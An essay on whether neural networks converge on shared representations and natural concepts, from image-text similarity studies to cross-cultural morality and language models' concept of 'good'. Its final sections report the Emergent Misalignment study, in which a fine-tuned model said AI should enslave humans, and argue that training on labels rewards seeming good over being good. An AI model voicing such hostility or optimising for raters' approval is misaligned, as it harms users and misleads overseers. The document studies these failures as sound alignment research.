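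Most recent studies compare networks without joining them. Each network turns an input into a list of numbers, so researchers can measure how close together it places any two inputs. Huh and colleagues compared image networks with language models as follows:

1. Take 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions.
2. For each picture, find the ten other pictures that the image network places closest to it.
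3. For that picture's caption, find the ten other captions that the language model places closest.
4. Count how many of the ten pictures belong with one of the ten captions, divide by ten, and average over all the pictures.

A score of 1 means that the two networks always find the same neighbours. Unrelated networks would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01.

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image networks with one another, using a similar measure. Networks that did well on a wide range of visual tasks were more alike than networks that did badly. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a 2021 paper had called this possibility the "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's remark about happy families. Huh and colleagues also compared the image networks with language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the image networks, even though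 it had learned only from text. The highest score was only about 0.16, which means the two networks shared fewer than two neighbours in ten.

According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, neural networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues suggest that this happens because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best solution, and training favours simple solutions.

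They also prove convergence in an idealised world. Take how often two observations occur close together and divide it by how often they would by chance. Certain networks learn to make the similarity of the two observations match the logarithm of this ratio. Suppose a cup and a saucer each appear in 1% of moments. By chance they would appear together in 0.01% of moments. If they actually appear together in 0.5%, the ratio is 50 and the similarity is log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. Now suppose a camera and a diary both record every event, each with its own code, and no two events share a code. The ratio is 50 in both records, so a network trained on the pictures and one trained on the diary learn the same similarities.

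Real pictures and captions don't meet this condition. Huh and colleagues note that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and most captions leave out nearly everything in the picture. They found that more detailed captions brought the two kinds of network closer together, which fits their theory. But the result they prove also depends on which events people recorded. If people photograph and write about the same small selection of events, two perfect learners will converge on the statistics of that selection.

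### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which larger networks can get higher similarity scores even if they don't learn more of the same things. First, larger networks describe each input with more numbers, and when there are many numbers and few inputs, some measures give high similarity scores even to unrelated networks. Second, larger networks have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, while networks with 24 and 40 layers have 960.

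Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random one, then repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. Doing this many times shows what scores chance can produce. They choose a threshold t that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed, and convert a real score s to (s − t)/(1 − t), or to zero if s is below t. For example, with invented numbers, a score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.35 becomes 0.08, while a score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.14, so the lower original score is the better sign of a real resemblance.

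Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of image and language networks, again with 1,024 pictures and captions. They tested measures of global similarity, which use how close a network places every pair of items, and measures of shared neighbours. For one widely used global measure, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, and similarity no longer grew systematically with size. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The networks increasingly agreed about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours are. According to EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), cars end up near other cars and animals near animals, even if the larger layout differs.

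The result about global similarity is in dispute. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that calibrating a score based on the best match over all layers can itself remove a trend. In one family of language models, this calibration turned a correlation of 0.68 between model size and global similarity into one of −0.85. The trend kept its direction when they calibrated the score at one fixed layer, either in the middle of the network or at the end. They conclude that global convergence "remains open". That seems right, since Gröger and colleagues weakened the main evidence for convergence but didn't show that it doesn't happen.

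### Shared categories without a shared map

The loss of global similarity doesn't prevent two networks from sharing everyday categories. Two people can agree about which things are dogs and which are chairs while disagreeing about whether dogs are more like fish or more like sofas. Similarly, two networks share the category "dog" if both group dogs together and apart from other things, even if they arrange those other things differently.

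Shared neighbours aren't proof of shared categories, just as speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese could agree about which containers were similar and still group them differently by name. Networks can also agree completely about categories and still get a low score for shared neighbours. For example, two networks could sort 1,024 pictures into the same 16 equal categories but arrange the pictures inside each category in unrelated ways. Each network would then pick a picture's ten nearest neighbours from the 63 others in its category, so on average the two choices would overlap by 10/63, or 0.16. This is about the highest score that Huh and colleagues found between pictures and text.

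In a larger collection of 15 million pictures in the same 16 categories, each picture would have about 940,000 others in its category, so two unrelated choices of ten would almost never overlap. If the networks instead picked the nearest 1% of the whole collection, or 150,000 pictures, the overlap would again be 0.16.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found roughly this pattern in real networks. As the collection grew from 1,024 pictures to 15 million, the overlap between an image network's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008, but the overlap among the nearest 1% stayed stable. Pairs of image networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the same test. The finer arrangement was therefore similar within each group but different between the two. For a picture of a car, the image network might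 find another car in the same pose, while the language model might find a caption about the same model of car in any pose.

Shi and colleagues' figures for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled classes, are less clear-cut. When they compared the order of similarities inside each class, agreement between image and language networks was 77–85% of the agreement between different image networks, but it was only 51–58% when they ordered all the pictures at once. The disagreement inside categories is therefore real, but perhaps less complete than the neighbour test suggests. They also attribute at least part of the fall in shared neighbours to the size of the collection, since ten neighbours cover a shorter distance in a larger one.

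It would be easy to make too much of the agreement about broad categories, because the captions often name them. A language model that reads "a dog on a beach" and "a dog asleep" has been told what the pictures have in common. Two later studies also suggest that the text matters a great deal:

- Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared 21 language models with an image network. The correlation between a model's general knowledge and its similarity to the image network was 0.46 with short Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed ones that people had written for the purpose. Scores between the two kinds of network rose above 0.3 with good captions, but networks of the same kind still reached about 0.5.
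- *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that a text network with 109 million adjustable numbers reached 0.184 after training on the text that accompanied 940 million web images. A general language model with 72 billion reached only 0.154.

The second result is hard to explain by size alone, because the small network was trained on image captions and came to resemble networks that process images.

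All these scores measure what a network contains, which may differ from what it uses. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) instead examines how small changes inside a network affect its output. It reports that language and vision models roughly agree on this measure once one model's space is rotated to fit the other's, and it tests whether directions from one model also steer the other. This is closer to a direct test of whether models share concepts.

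### Typical birds and odd ones out

Two networks could share categories that no person would recognise, so researchers also compare networks with people. One method uses typicality. For example, people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. If categories are clusters, typical members should lie near the centre. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) shows how differences in typicality could arise in a simple network. It describes learning as the discovery of a few main distinctions between items, such as plant versus animal. An item's typicality is its position along the relevant distinction, which depends on which properties occur together in the data.

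Psychologists have collected many human typicality ratings that can be compared with models. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) uses three classic collections, which cover 48 items in 8 categories, 552 in 10, and 449 in 18. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) found language models only moderately sensitive to typicality. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) measured how the probability of a category name changed when only the item in the sentence changed. In nearly all categories, models gave the name a higher probability after a more typical item, though the size of the effect varied a lot between categories.

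The models that fill in a missing word became less certain as items became less typical, as we might expect, but those that predict the next word became more certain. These studies are also weak evidence about the world, because a model could learn which birds are typical just from how people write. People probably write "bird" near "robin" more often than near "penguin".

Pictures allow a more direct comparison between networks and people. In the odd-one-out task, people look at three images and choose the one least like the others. A network's choice is the image left over when the two it places closest together are paired. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that a linear adjustment, which stretches and turns the network's space, substantially improved agreement with people, even on images that weren't used to fit the adjustment.

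Google DeepMind researchers took this further in a study published in *Nature* in November 2025. An earlier version, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), tested networks on three kinds of choice among three images. Some trios contained images from broadly different categories, some contained images from within one category, and others tested whether a network could find the boundary of a category. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

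| Kind of choice | Networks before adjustment | Networks after adjustment | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| At a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

A network's accuracy can be higher than the rate at which people agree with one another, because the answer most people chose counts as correct, and most individuals sometimes choose a different one.

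The biggest problem is in the first row, where one standard image classifier scored 36%, hardly better than guessing, when it had to relate different categories. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most of the networks picked the cat, apparently because of background colour and texture. On a map of one network's representations, animals, food and furniture were jumbled together. In another example, a lizard ended up close to plants and fruit.

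To make the adjustment, the researchers first trained a small adapter on an existing network, using human odd-one-out choices about a few thousand images. The adapted network then made millions of such choices about a million other images. Finally, the researchers trained other networks to imitate those choices. Afterwards, the same map had separate regions for animals, food and furniture.

The last row looks like the best evidence for natural categories, but the way the networks were trained weakens it. Many were already close to human agreement about where a category ends, but these had learned either from category labels or by matching images with text, so human categories were already part of their training. The others did worse, including one that had learned to write captions, which scored 70%. For the broad groups "animal" and "food", the networks needed human judgements before they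 sorted images as people do. That counts against the idea that any good learner will find these groups in ordinary photographs, although separating food from furniture would be more useful for a creature that had to eat than for an image classifier.

Two findings favour the hypothesis. First, the small adapter could not have taught a network much about animals, so most of the necessary information was probably there already, even though it wasn't the main influence on which images were close together. Second, the adjusted networks did better in 32 of 40 comparisons on other tasks, which involved learning to classify images from a single labelled example of each class. We wouldn't expect human groupings to help if they were arbitrary. But the classes were also human categories, such as kinds of pets and flowers, so the improvement may partly show that human judgements help with tests based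 on human categories.

### Apples and toasters

A network and a person may have different concepts even when they agree about every ordinary picture. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, the 2026 post that proposes a weaker alternative to natural abstractions, argues this with the example of an apple. Standard classifiers recognise apples well, and networks trained on unlabelled photographs also develop a concept of an apple. But a tiny, deliberately chosen change to a picture of an apple can make a classifier confident that it shows a toaster, while a person sees the same apple with a little noise. Altering an image to make it as apple-like as possible for the network also moves it away from what people would call an apple.

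A simplified classifier shows how such a small change can matter. Suppose a picture consists of 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and the classifier computes its "toaster" score by multiplying each number by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. Changing every number by 0.01 in a random direction typically shifts the score by only about 0.04, because most of the effects cancel. If we instead change each number by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score, the effects add up and the score rises by 15. Ordinary photographs hardly ever contain such a pattern, so tests on them don't reveal the problem.

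A state inside a network might respond both to apples and to certain patterns of noise. Whether it represents apples or "apples or that noise" is a practical version of an old philosophical puzzle. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores can't settle such questions. Without an account of what determines a representation's content, two networks may seem to share a concept when they share only a correlation. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses its representations in a task.

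Changing how networks learn can narrow the gap. According to the post, Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several versions of each image at different resolutions and required the answer to stay the same across them. Fooling the classifiers then took much more visible changes. Turning a cloud into a mountain involved adding a dark outline and using the white parts of the cloud as snow. Turning an elephant into a dinosaur involved colouring it green and giving it spikes. A plausible reason is that shrinking an image averages neighbouring points, so fine noise cancels out and only larger changes survive.

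The post concludes that human-like concepts of mountains and elephants are convergent, but only for networks with something like this requirement. It compares these concepts to a shark's body shape. Dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved nearly the same shape because it works well in water, but all three already had backbones. Squid, which hunt in the same seas but have no backbone, look quite different.

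The experiment may support natural latents more than the post suggests. An answer that must stay the same at every resolution has to depend on information present in both the coarse and fine images. This is the redundancy condition, with each version of the image as a part. On this reading, the ordinary classifier went wrong because it relied on details that appear in only one part, and requiring the same answer at every resolution pushed it towards a better latent. However, people chose resolutions as the parts, and the experiment doesn't show that a network would have done so by itself.

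### What agreement between similar learners can show

Image networks may agree on a category because they were trained and designed in similar ways. They learn from overlapping collections of photographs and often have to recognise things that people have names for. Huh and colleagues add that researchers tend to aim for systems that perform as people do, so designs that work in a less human way may never get built. If these networks would agree whether or not the world singles out a category, their agreement isn't much evidence that it does.

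*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* treats the naturalness of a category as a matter of how much two learners need to share to form it, not as a yes-or-no question. It predicts that aliens who live under the same physics will discover arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects. Aliens of roughly our size, in similar surroundings, should also have categories like liquids, containers, paths and tools. Only aliens who study the Earth or learn from human data should be expected to have the categories of apples, chairs and money. This ordering is sensible, but nobody has tested it. The author worries more about whether language models have learned a natural concept of good, which may require learners to share even more.

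The main reply, made in the comments, was that two pressures learners share are nearly universal, since any mind benefits from predicting well and has limited time and memory. If these pressures alone lead different learners to the same concept, the commenter saw little difference between a convergent abstraction and a natural one. Another commenter compared the two to wings and the laws of flight. Wings evolved several times only because physics limits what can fly, so their repeated evolution and the laws behind it are parts of the same phenomenon.

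The reply is strong for concepts like solid objects, which help to predict almost everything. It is weaker for categories whose value depends on what a mind has to predict. A classifier that only has to name the object in a photograph can do so without placing foxes nearer to cats than to starfish, and the DeepMind results suggest that this happened. The classifier was under pressure to predict well and economically, but it had to predict labels, whereas a fox has to predict what other animals will do. The first commenter accepted that the hypothesis loses much of its interest if convergence also requires more specific pressures.

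A second dispute was over whether clusters exist independently of how similarity is measured. One critic observed that colours close together on one standard scale can be far apart on another, so different minds might agree only because they happen to use similar scales. A defender answered that the theory uses information, which doesn't depend on the scale. Suppose a picture shows dots from two sources, and someone smoothly stretches and bends it until no groups are visible. As long as the distortion is reversible, each dot's position still carries the same information about its source.

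That answer works for the definition of a natural latent, because reversible changes leave the quantities in both conditions unchanged, but it works less well for actual learners. The defender conceded that people could no longer see the two groups in the bent picture, and a network with limited time might miss them too.

A stronger test would compare learners that share as little as possible. Researchers could train one network on unlabelled video from cameras that nobody aims and another on sonar or touch, give the two different tasks, and then check whether both separate dogs from cats. They would also need to search for small changes that fool each network, because agreement on ordinary examples misled people about the apple.

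## Honesty, love and goodness

A camera and a sonar could both detect a dog, but they could detect honesty or goodness only through what people do and say. Debates about whether such categories are natural often conflate three claims. The first is that the things people care about, such as children, food, pain and freedom, are natural categories. The second is that "human values" as a whole is a natural category, meaning that a compact summary captures how people weigh those things against one another. The third is that "good" is a natural category, meaning that a wide range of minds would form a concept that matches ours.

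Suppose Alice must choose between a well-paid job abroad and staying near her sick mother. An alien that understood jobs, money, illness and mothers would have all the concepts the first claim requires, but it couldn't yet predict her choice. If people care about 20 things and each has one of five levels of importance, there are 5^20, or about 95 trillion, possible sets of values. So all 20 things could be natural even if no particular weighting of them is. Even an alien that predicted Alice's choice perfectly might have no view on whether she chose well.

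Wentworth distinguishes the first two claims. An overview of the hypothesis attributed to him a probability of about 70% that many systems trained to predict would develop a simple internal representation of human values. He replied that the 70% was for the weaker claim that the hypothesis holds and the inputs to human values (the things people care about) are natural. By then he had raised that figure to at least 85%. He was less sure that human values are themselves natural, mainly because they differ so much between distant cultures.

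Cultural differences weaken the first claim less. In Wentworth's example, people who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but they recognise it as a distinct thing as soon as they see it. It is much harder to think of an experience that would lead any two cultures to weigh honour against mercy in the same way.

### What people want and what they say is good

In his 2024 post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth examined his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Wentworth guessed that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, and put the chance that Yudkowsky is right about this at 10–20%. This fits the earlier 85% reasonably well, but both figures are personal estimates and neither is about goodness.

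In a 2025 post, *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, Wentworth distinguishes goodness from a person's values, which he describes as roughly whatever they yearn for when they imagine it. His own include a great night of dancing and a working mathematical theory of minds. He describes goodness as roughly whatever people tell one another they should value, which children learn from parents, teachers, religion and films. Some of what they learn, such as the rule against stealing, helps everyone get more of what they want. Other parts seem designed to make children easier to manage.

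Loving connection is a large part of both values and goodness, but the two conflict in other areas. Many communities have told gay men not to be attracted to men, which caused shame and secrecy and seldom changed the attraction. Wentworth still warns against ignoring goodness, because people who do tend to end up friendless, broke or in prison.

If he is right about what the words mean, goodness may be easier to recover than values. Someone could learn most of what a community calls good from any large group of its parents, sermons and films, so redundancy holds about as well as it does for laws. They would learn little from the same sources about desires that people hide. But as with laws, goodness would be natural only relative to one community, and it would not account for everything else the parents and sermons have in common.

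Commenters thought Wentworth's division was too clean. One described a 12-year-old girl who loves a style of dress because older girls wear it, and who would be insulted to hear that she was only copying them. Wentworth agreed that the taste counts as her own once the clothes themselves trigger the yearning, whatever its origin, but not if she yearns to be liked. Another commenter valued helping sick friends but felt only annoyance at the thought of delivering groceries to them. That objection is hard to answer, since people often use "values" to mean principles they hold against their inclinations.

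A third asked about a sadist who enjoys torturing animals and has learned from everyone else that it is wrong. Wentworth replied that the sadist would still have practical reasons to refrain, such as keeping his friends. He added that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, then by their own values they should do it. On this view, an alien could not discover a moral standard that is independent of what each community values.

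Moral realists, who believe that some moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks, would reject that conclusion. To show that goodness is a natural latent, they would also have to show that people can recover it from parts of the world. People could not recover a moral truth that never influenced what anyone did or believed.

### Justice compared with trees

One of Wentworth's early commenters proposed asking how much a concept depends on the thing it describes, and how much on the history and biology of the people who have it. The concept of a tree depends mostly on trees. Part of the concept of justice may come from game theory, the mathematics of how agents do best when the result depends on what others do. But the commenter expected much of the rest to come from human social instincts, which are complicated and could easily have evolved differently.

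Suppose two people catch 12 fish together. One catches eight, and the other has more children to feed. They could divide the fish equally, by catch or by need, and any of these rules prevents a fight if both accept it. Game theory explains why they need a rule, but doesn't determine which one. They could also compromise anywhere between the three, so the possible rules form a continuous range, like colours, with no gaps separating them into clusters.

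Experiments suggest that fairness has a common core but varies widely between societies. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. Players who cared only about money would accept any offer, so nobody would need to offer much. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the game in a project covering 15 small-scale societies, and this selfish prediction failed in all of them. But average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people rejected offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation.

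An observer who knew only the rules of the game would therefore predict people badly, and one who had learned about fairness in Peru would still be wrong about Lamalera. Another commenter concluded that infinitely many moralities are valid, which would rule out even a short list of natural ones. The fish example partly supports this, but the offers were far from random, so people may actually live by a much narrower range of moralities.

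### Love, humour and reflective concepts

A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* accepted natural abstractions in general but made an exception for concepts that depend on the kind of mind that has them, giving love, humour and probably consciousness as examples. Whether a joke is funny depends on what the listener was expecting, so a mind that never forms such expectations would not find it funny.

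Yudkowsky made a related argument in a comment on Wentworth's 2024 post. He wouldn't be surprised if an AI had distinct thoughts about electrons, since those help to predict the natural world. He expected more divergence in concepts about actions, and the most in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. For example, people have the concept "easy to understand", but a machine that never experiences effort might instead sort problems by which of seven methods works on them. Yudkowsky counts human values as heavily reflective. Another commenter argued that this is plausible because people care about their own happiness and pain, and about having control over their own futures. By contrast, a robot that only tries to minimise the amount of blue in the world would need to refer to itself only if it were blue.

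The best reply is that an AI could need these concepts to predict people even if it didn't need them to describe itself. One commenter argued that human values depend on human internals, but so does everything else humans do, and an efficient model of a world full of humans should therefore contain their values as fairly explicit variables. It should also contain what people would come to value after more thought. Knowing the right answer to a mathematics problem helps predict the mistakes students will make, and knowing what people are trying to say similarly helps predict what they will say when they struggle to explain what they care about.

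Love is a reasonable candidate for a latent over a person's behaviour, even if only a creature with similar feelings can know what it is like. A parent who loves a child feeds her, worries when she is late and spends money on her that he could have spent on himself. These behaviours go together, and an observer can infer the attachment from any few of them, just as they could recognise a dog from its face or its bark. An observer who already knows about the attachment learns less about the parent's spending from seeing him worry than one who doesn't.

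So "human values are natural" can mean that aliens would form the concept on their own or that they would form it if they studied us. The reply to Yudkowsky supports only the second meaning. Another participant in these debates thought niceness and cooperation were more likely to be natural than human values as a whole, but conceded that even these might be natural only in a world populated mainly by human minds.

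### Too many candidates

Even an alien that studied us closely might not know which concept we mean by "human values". Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, raised this problem in 2022 in *One problem with natural abstractions is there's too many of them*. The phrase could refer to what people's choices reveal, what they say they care about, what they would endorse after long reflection, or what their communities teach. Each of these helps to predict something. For example, the values revealed by people's choices help predict what they will buy, and their stated values help predict their speeches. If all four concepts are natural, we can't choose between them by asking which is natural.

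*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some abstractions are more natural than others. It measures naturalness by how strongly efficient learning methods favour a concept and how simply a model can represent it. It suggests that the most natural version of human values is a minimal model of what the candidate models have in common, rather than any one of them. When a commenter asked what such a model would be good for, the author answered that it would be safe for a powerful system to pursue.

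That answer is hard to accept without more argument. Suppose a smoker keeps buying cigarettes but says he wants to quit, and would still say so after any amount of reflection. A summary of what his choices, statements and considered judgements have in common doesn't settle whether he should have a cigarette. A minimal model leaves out exactly the cases where the candidates conflict, which is where people most need to know which concept to use. The common part meets the redundancy condition for a natural latent but probably falls well short of the mediation condition.

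### Ant traps, ambushes and white flags

Honesty looks more promising than values as a whole, because it concerns something definite that passes between agents. One reader proposed it as a test case for the theory and explored its limits with the example of an ant trap, which contains poison that ants carry home as food. Whoever sets the trap deceives the ants, or does something very similar, yet few people would call that dishonest. The reader suspected that honesty might apply only between agents of roughly equal standing who trade with one another, and worried that efforts to make AI systems honest with people might therefore be aiming at a concept that doesn't apply between the two.

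An ambush in wartime is a harder case, since both sides are human. The soldiers lying in wait want the enemy to believe the road is clear, but readers hesitated to call this dishonest. They did not hesitate to call it dishonest when soldiers wave a white flag and then shoot the enemies who come to accept their surrender.

A false white flag and an ambush can be distinguished without relying on anyone's approval. Both armies benefit from having a signal for surrender, and each false flag makes that signal less believable. Suppose that honouring a genuine white flag saves a commander 10 soldiers on average, while walking into a trap loses him 90. If a share q of flags is false, honouring one saves an average of 10(1 − q) − 90q soldiers. This is positive only when q is below 0.1, so once more than a tenth of flags are false, a commander who wants to save his soldiers should ignore them all.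 An ambush doesn't undermine a shared signal in this way, because no army relies on its enemy to keep the roads clear.

States that expected to fight one another have written the same distinction into law. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits soldiers from feigning surrender to kill, injure or capture an enemy, but explicitly allows camouflage and decoys. Among animals, the fork-tailed drongo, a southern African bird, gives alarm calls when a predator approaches, but also gives false ones to frighten other animals away from food. Tom Flower and colleagues reported in 2014 that the victims respond less when a drongo repeats the same false call, and that drongos get around this by switching to a different one. The value of a signal depends on how often it is true, whatever instincts the listeners have.

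This is good evidence that "abusing a signal others rely on" is a natural category among agents that communicate. But the word "honesty" also carries a judgement, and another commenter compared it to "pest" and "contamination", which do the same. Someone growing lettuces may call a rabbit a pest when someone who keeps rabbits would not, though both know the same facts about the animal. Likewise, soldiers tend to describe their own tricks as clever and the enemy's as dishonest. People may hesitate over the ambush simply because they think ambushes are sometimes justified.

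We can test whether approval is part of a word's meaning by exchanging the two sides in a trick while keeping every other fact the same, including who believed what. If the speaker's description changes, approval is part of the meaning. An alien could still learn when English speakers use such a word, but would have to model the speakers' loyalties as well as the deception.

Linguists have studied a narrower word, "lie". In 1981 Linda Coleman and Paul Kay gave English speakers eight stories covering every combination of three features: whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. Participants judged statements with all three features to be clear lies, statements with none to be clearly not lies, and the rest to be somewhere in between. The speaker's belief that the statement was false mattered most, and actual falsehood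 mattered least. Eve Danziger later reported that Mopan Maya speakers in Belize often call a false statement a lie even when the speaker believed it. Both groups judge by facts that an outsider could check, but they prioritize different ones.

### Sixty societies and seven kinds of cooperation

Anthropologists have tested whether game theory can explain what people approve of. Oliver Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, started from recurring problems of cooperation and predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven ways of solving them:

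- helping relatives
- helping one's group
- returning favours
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed goods
- respecting other people's property

They then searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for moral judgements of this behaviour. Of 962 judgements, 961 were favourable. The one exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of the owner.

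If we treat whole societies as the parts, this looks very much like redundancy. Someone who knows that one society admires people who return favours can predict with some confidence that a distant society does too. This agreement across societies is stronger evidence than agreement between random batches of people within one society, since almost any collection would show agreement of that kind.

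But Curry and colleagues began with seven kinds of behaviour and checked whether people approved of them, so they couldn't measure how much of a society's morality lies outside the list. Ethnographers also don't write down everything their hosts believe. The study found most of the seven values in most of the 60 societies, but didn't find all seven in every society.

Agreement on the values also doesn't determine how people handle conflicts between them. A judge whose brother is on trial may have to choose between helping a relative and respecting the victim's property. Seven values can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so societies could approve of all seven and still disagree about many hard cases. This is another reason claims about "human values" as a whole need much more evidence than claims about particular things people value.

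*Moral Universals* (Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry, 2024) used software to count words associated with each value in accounts of 256 societies, including the original 60. It again found most of the values in most societies, with minor differences between regions and between ways of getting food. Counting words is cruder than coding by hand, since an author can mention bravery without anyone having praised it, but the results agreed reasonably well with the earlier hand coding.

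Societies also differ over what makes an act wrong. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) told people in ten societies stories about harmful acts, such as taking someone else's bag, done either deliberately or by accident. Whether the act was deliberate greatly affected how severely people judged it in Los Angeles, but mattered far less on Yasawa, an island in Fiji. Everyone disapproved of theft, but an observer who learned the concept of wrongdoing in one place would misjudge cases in the other.

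All these people are human, so the agreement could come from shared instincts as easily as from the structure of cooperation. But the theory has the advantage of predicting which values other creatures should share. Any agents that meet repeatedly should have some use for returning favours. Deferring to superiors and helping relatives would probably mean something very different to an intelligent species that lived like ants, with most of a colony descended from one queen.

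### Emotion words in 2,474 languages

Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion Semantics Show Both Cultural Variation and Universal Structure*, compared emotion words in 2,474 languages from 20 families. Languages often have one word for related meanings, such as Russian *ruka*, which can mean either a hand or an arm. For each family, the researchers drew a network of 24 emotion concepts, linking two concepts more strongly when more languages use the same word for both.

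The networks differed a good deal. Anxiety was closely related to fear in the Tai-Kadai languages of Southeast Asia and southern China, but to grief and regret in the Austroasiatic languages, which include Vietnamese and Khmer. Language families geographically closer to each other had more similar networks, which suggests that contact between peoples or shared descent affects how they group emotions.

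Love is one of the concepts that vary between languages. The Samoan word *alofa* is usually translated as "love" but also covers pity and compassion. An alien that learned only the word would therefore learn a different category in Samoa than in England. Samoan parents may still be attached to their children in the same way as English ones, because a single word can cover several concepts.

Every language family still distinguished emotions mainly by how pleasant they are and how much they rouse the body. Pleasantness is close to a basic sense of "good" and "bad". Its importance also fits earlier work by the psychologist Charles Osgood, whose team asked people in more than 20 language communities to rate words on scales such as strong–weak and fast–slow. Words nearly always differed most in how good or bad people found what they described.

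"Good for me" is a strong candidate for a concept that all humans share, and perhaps also other animals that seek some things and avoid others. But it is very different from moral goodness. A thief may enjoy a stolen meal, for example, while the victim objects to the thief having it.

### Whether language models have learned "good"

In 2026 this became a practical dispute about language models. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 led some people to believe that training can find a fairly general and perhaps natural concept of good. If they are right, people could more safely hand important decisions to AI systems. There might even be a danger that developers would retrain a good system to serve their own narrower goals.

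The post's author accepts that Opus 3 may be genuinely good but isn't convinced that its concept of goodness is natural. The concept might match ours in ordinary cases but differ under pressure, as image classifiers' concept of an apple does. Training a model further by rewarding its successes would then be risky, because it could push the model towards actions that fit its concept but not ours. The author doesn't claim to know whether the concept is natural.

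Commenters disagreed about where the human concept of "good" comes from. One guessed that not many kinds of agent would arrive at it, but that it might be natural for an agent whose job is to predict humans, which describes a language model quite well. Another argued that moral instincts are adaptations of a social primate that lives in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals, so humans should converge on the concept but other agents may not. One reply was that having an instinct is different from having a concept, since people are neither wholly selfish nor wholly altruistic, yet understand both ideas. By the same reasoning, a model without human instincts could learn the human concept of good from text.

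Understanding the concept wouldn't make the model act on it, just as people who understand honesty still lie. But *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* reasonably argues that current systems have to grasp ideas like honesty and helpfulness very early, which makes those ideas more likely to shape their motives. Evolution couldn't attach our ancestors' desires to genetic fitness in this way, because they had no concept of it.

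In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user about them. The examples had no other connection to ethics. Afterwards, when asked a set of selected questions unrelated to code, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code to teach a security class.

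The second result matters because the code was the same and only the reason for writing it had changed. GPT-4o must already have represented something that connects sabotaging a stranger's program with wanting to enslave people. Researchers at OpenAI later found a pattern of activity inside the model associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the altered model behave better. So the model's behavior seems to depend on this pattern.

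The GPT-4o result is weaker evidence that the concept "bad" is natural. GPT-4o was trained on many stories in which villains are bad in several ways at once, so it may have learned "the sort of character people write as a villain" instead of "bad". These concepts overlap in most situations, so a better test would need cases where they differ, such as a sympathetic character who does serious harm through carelessness.

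### Good and seemingly good

Even if "good" is natural and a network has learned it, someone who wants the network to pursue good outcomes still has to find that concept among all the others. One commenter pointed out that "seems good but is actually bad" is probably natural too, since a model needs it to predict frauds, propaganda and what people regret. A search inside the network could find "good", "seems good" or a mixture of the two.

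Ordinary training could favour the concept "seems good to the people labelling" over the concept "good". Suppose people label 1,000 outcomes as good or bad, and mistake 20 bad outcomes for good ones. "Seems good to the people labelling" predicts every label, while "good" predicts only 980, so the other 20 have to be treated as random errors. With an assumed error rate of 2%, the probability of the labels under "good" is 0.02^20 × 0.98^980, or about 1 in 2^141. The labels therefore favour "seems good" by about 141 bits, and a learner would need a very strong prior preference for "good" to choose it anyway. More labels of the same quality would widen the gap, to about 1,410 bits with 10,000 labels.

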